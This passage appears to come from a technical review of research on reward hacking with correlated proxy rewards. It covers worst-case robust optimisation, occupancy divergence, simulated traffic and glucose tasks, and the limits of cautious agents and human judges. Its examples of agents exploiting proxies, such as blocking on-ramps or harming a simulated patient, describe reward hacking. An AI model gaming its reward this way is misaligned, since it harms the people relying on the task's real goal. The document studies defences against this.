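*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* builds on occupancy regularisation, which penalises a policy for moving away from the reference policy's occupancy. The new method considers every reward that has a given correlation $r$ with the proxy under the reference policy. It looks for the policy that does best under the least favourable of these rewards. If all rewards have mean 0 and variance 1 under the reference policy, this means maximising

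$$r\,J(\pi,\tilde R) - \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2 - J(\pi,\tilde R)^2}$$

where $J(\pi,\tilde R)$ is the policy's average proxy reward and $\chi^2$ is the divergence between the two occupancies. A policy can't raise the proxy reward without changing its occupancy, and the subtraction inside the root removes the part of the change that this requires. Only the remaining change can hurt the agent if the true reward differs from the proxy.

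The example with two regions shows the effect, with a proxy that is right in A and reversed in B, and $r$ equal to 0.9. The table compares the new worst case with the guarantee from Laidlaw and colleagues' theorem.

| Policy | Earlier guarantee | New worst case | Actual true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good states of A only | 0.60 | 0.76 | 1 |
| Only states with a proxy reward of 1, 95% of the time in A | 0.63 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
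| Bad states of B only | −1.91 | −1.79 | −1 |

The policy in the middle row changes occupancy no more than its gain in the proxy requires. Every reward with a correlation of 0.9 therefore gives it the same return, which is also its worst case.

The researchers trained agents in the four environments used for reward repair and on a chatbot task, with five runs per method. Their policies had better worst-case returns than those trained with occupancy regularisation, and competitive true returns. The better worst-case returns are partly expected, since the method optimises for them. A broader test in the traffic and pandemic simulations used 1,000 randomly sampled rewards at each level of correlation. The new policies generally had higher average returns in this test, and their returns varied less.

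Because the least favourable reward may be implausible, a second version allows only rewards that are weighted sums of known features, such as speed and acceleration in traffic. The worst case is then easier to interpret, since the weights show which feature the policy neglects. This version lost some of its advantage when the true reward included features that were absent from training.

### Caution at an unfamiliar opening

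Uncertainty measured by disagreement can be close to zero even where the proxy misleads the agent. Straight-line distance is a fixed formula, so annotators who apply it will agree perfectly, even at (3,4). Value estimates can also agree on a wrong answer if they all learn from the same misleading reward.

Estimates of occupancy have a similar weakness. In the pandemic and glucose simulations, the network that compared occupancies never identified a situation as new to the reference policy, whichever policy was tested. The researchers suspected that the network needed more training or couldn't recognise rare events. In other environments, training it for longer made policies spend less time in places the reference policy had never visited.

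More accurate estimates can create the opposite problem. Suppose the opening at (4,2) has a floor type that wasn't in the training maps. With the range of weights from the lava example, a cautious agent has to assume that stepping on it might reduce its reward by 10. If the goal is worth less than that, the agent stays on the near side, even though the opening is the only way through. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a cautious robot would avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold just as it avoids lava.

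Preparing for the least favourable reward has the same effect. If the reference policy never uses the opening, the worst case beyond it can be arbitrarily bad. If the reference policy spends a thousandth of its time on the far side and a new policy would spend half its time there, the divergence is at least 249. With $r = 0.9$, the average proxy reward would then have to rise by nearly 7 standard deviations before the method could guarantee any improvement.

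The agent could ask the designer, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest. But the questions in active inverse reward design ask the designer to compare behaviour in the training environment, so the answers can't reveal the value of a floor missing from that environment. The designer would have to think of the floor in advance and add it to a training map.

Reward repair doesn't require this foresight, because the agent's own attempts reveal the failures, but someone has to be able to recognise them. In the traffic simulation, a person who watched only the highway would see cars moving quickly and might prefer the policy that blocks the on-ramps. In the glucose simulation, an attempt lasts 5,760 steps, and a short clip might not show the harm to the patient. The simulated judge avoided both problems because it scored whole attempts with the true reward. A human judge would have to estimate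 that reward from what they could see.
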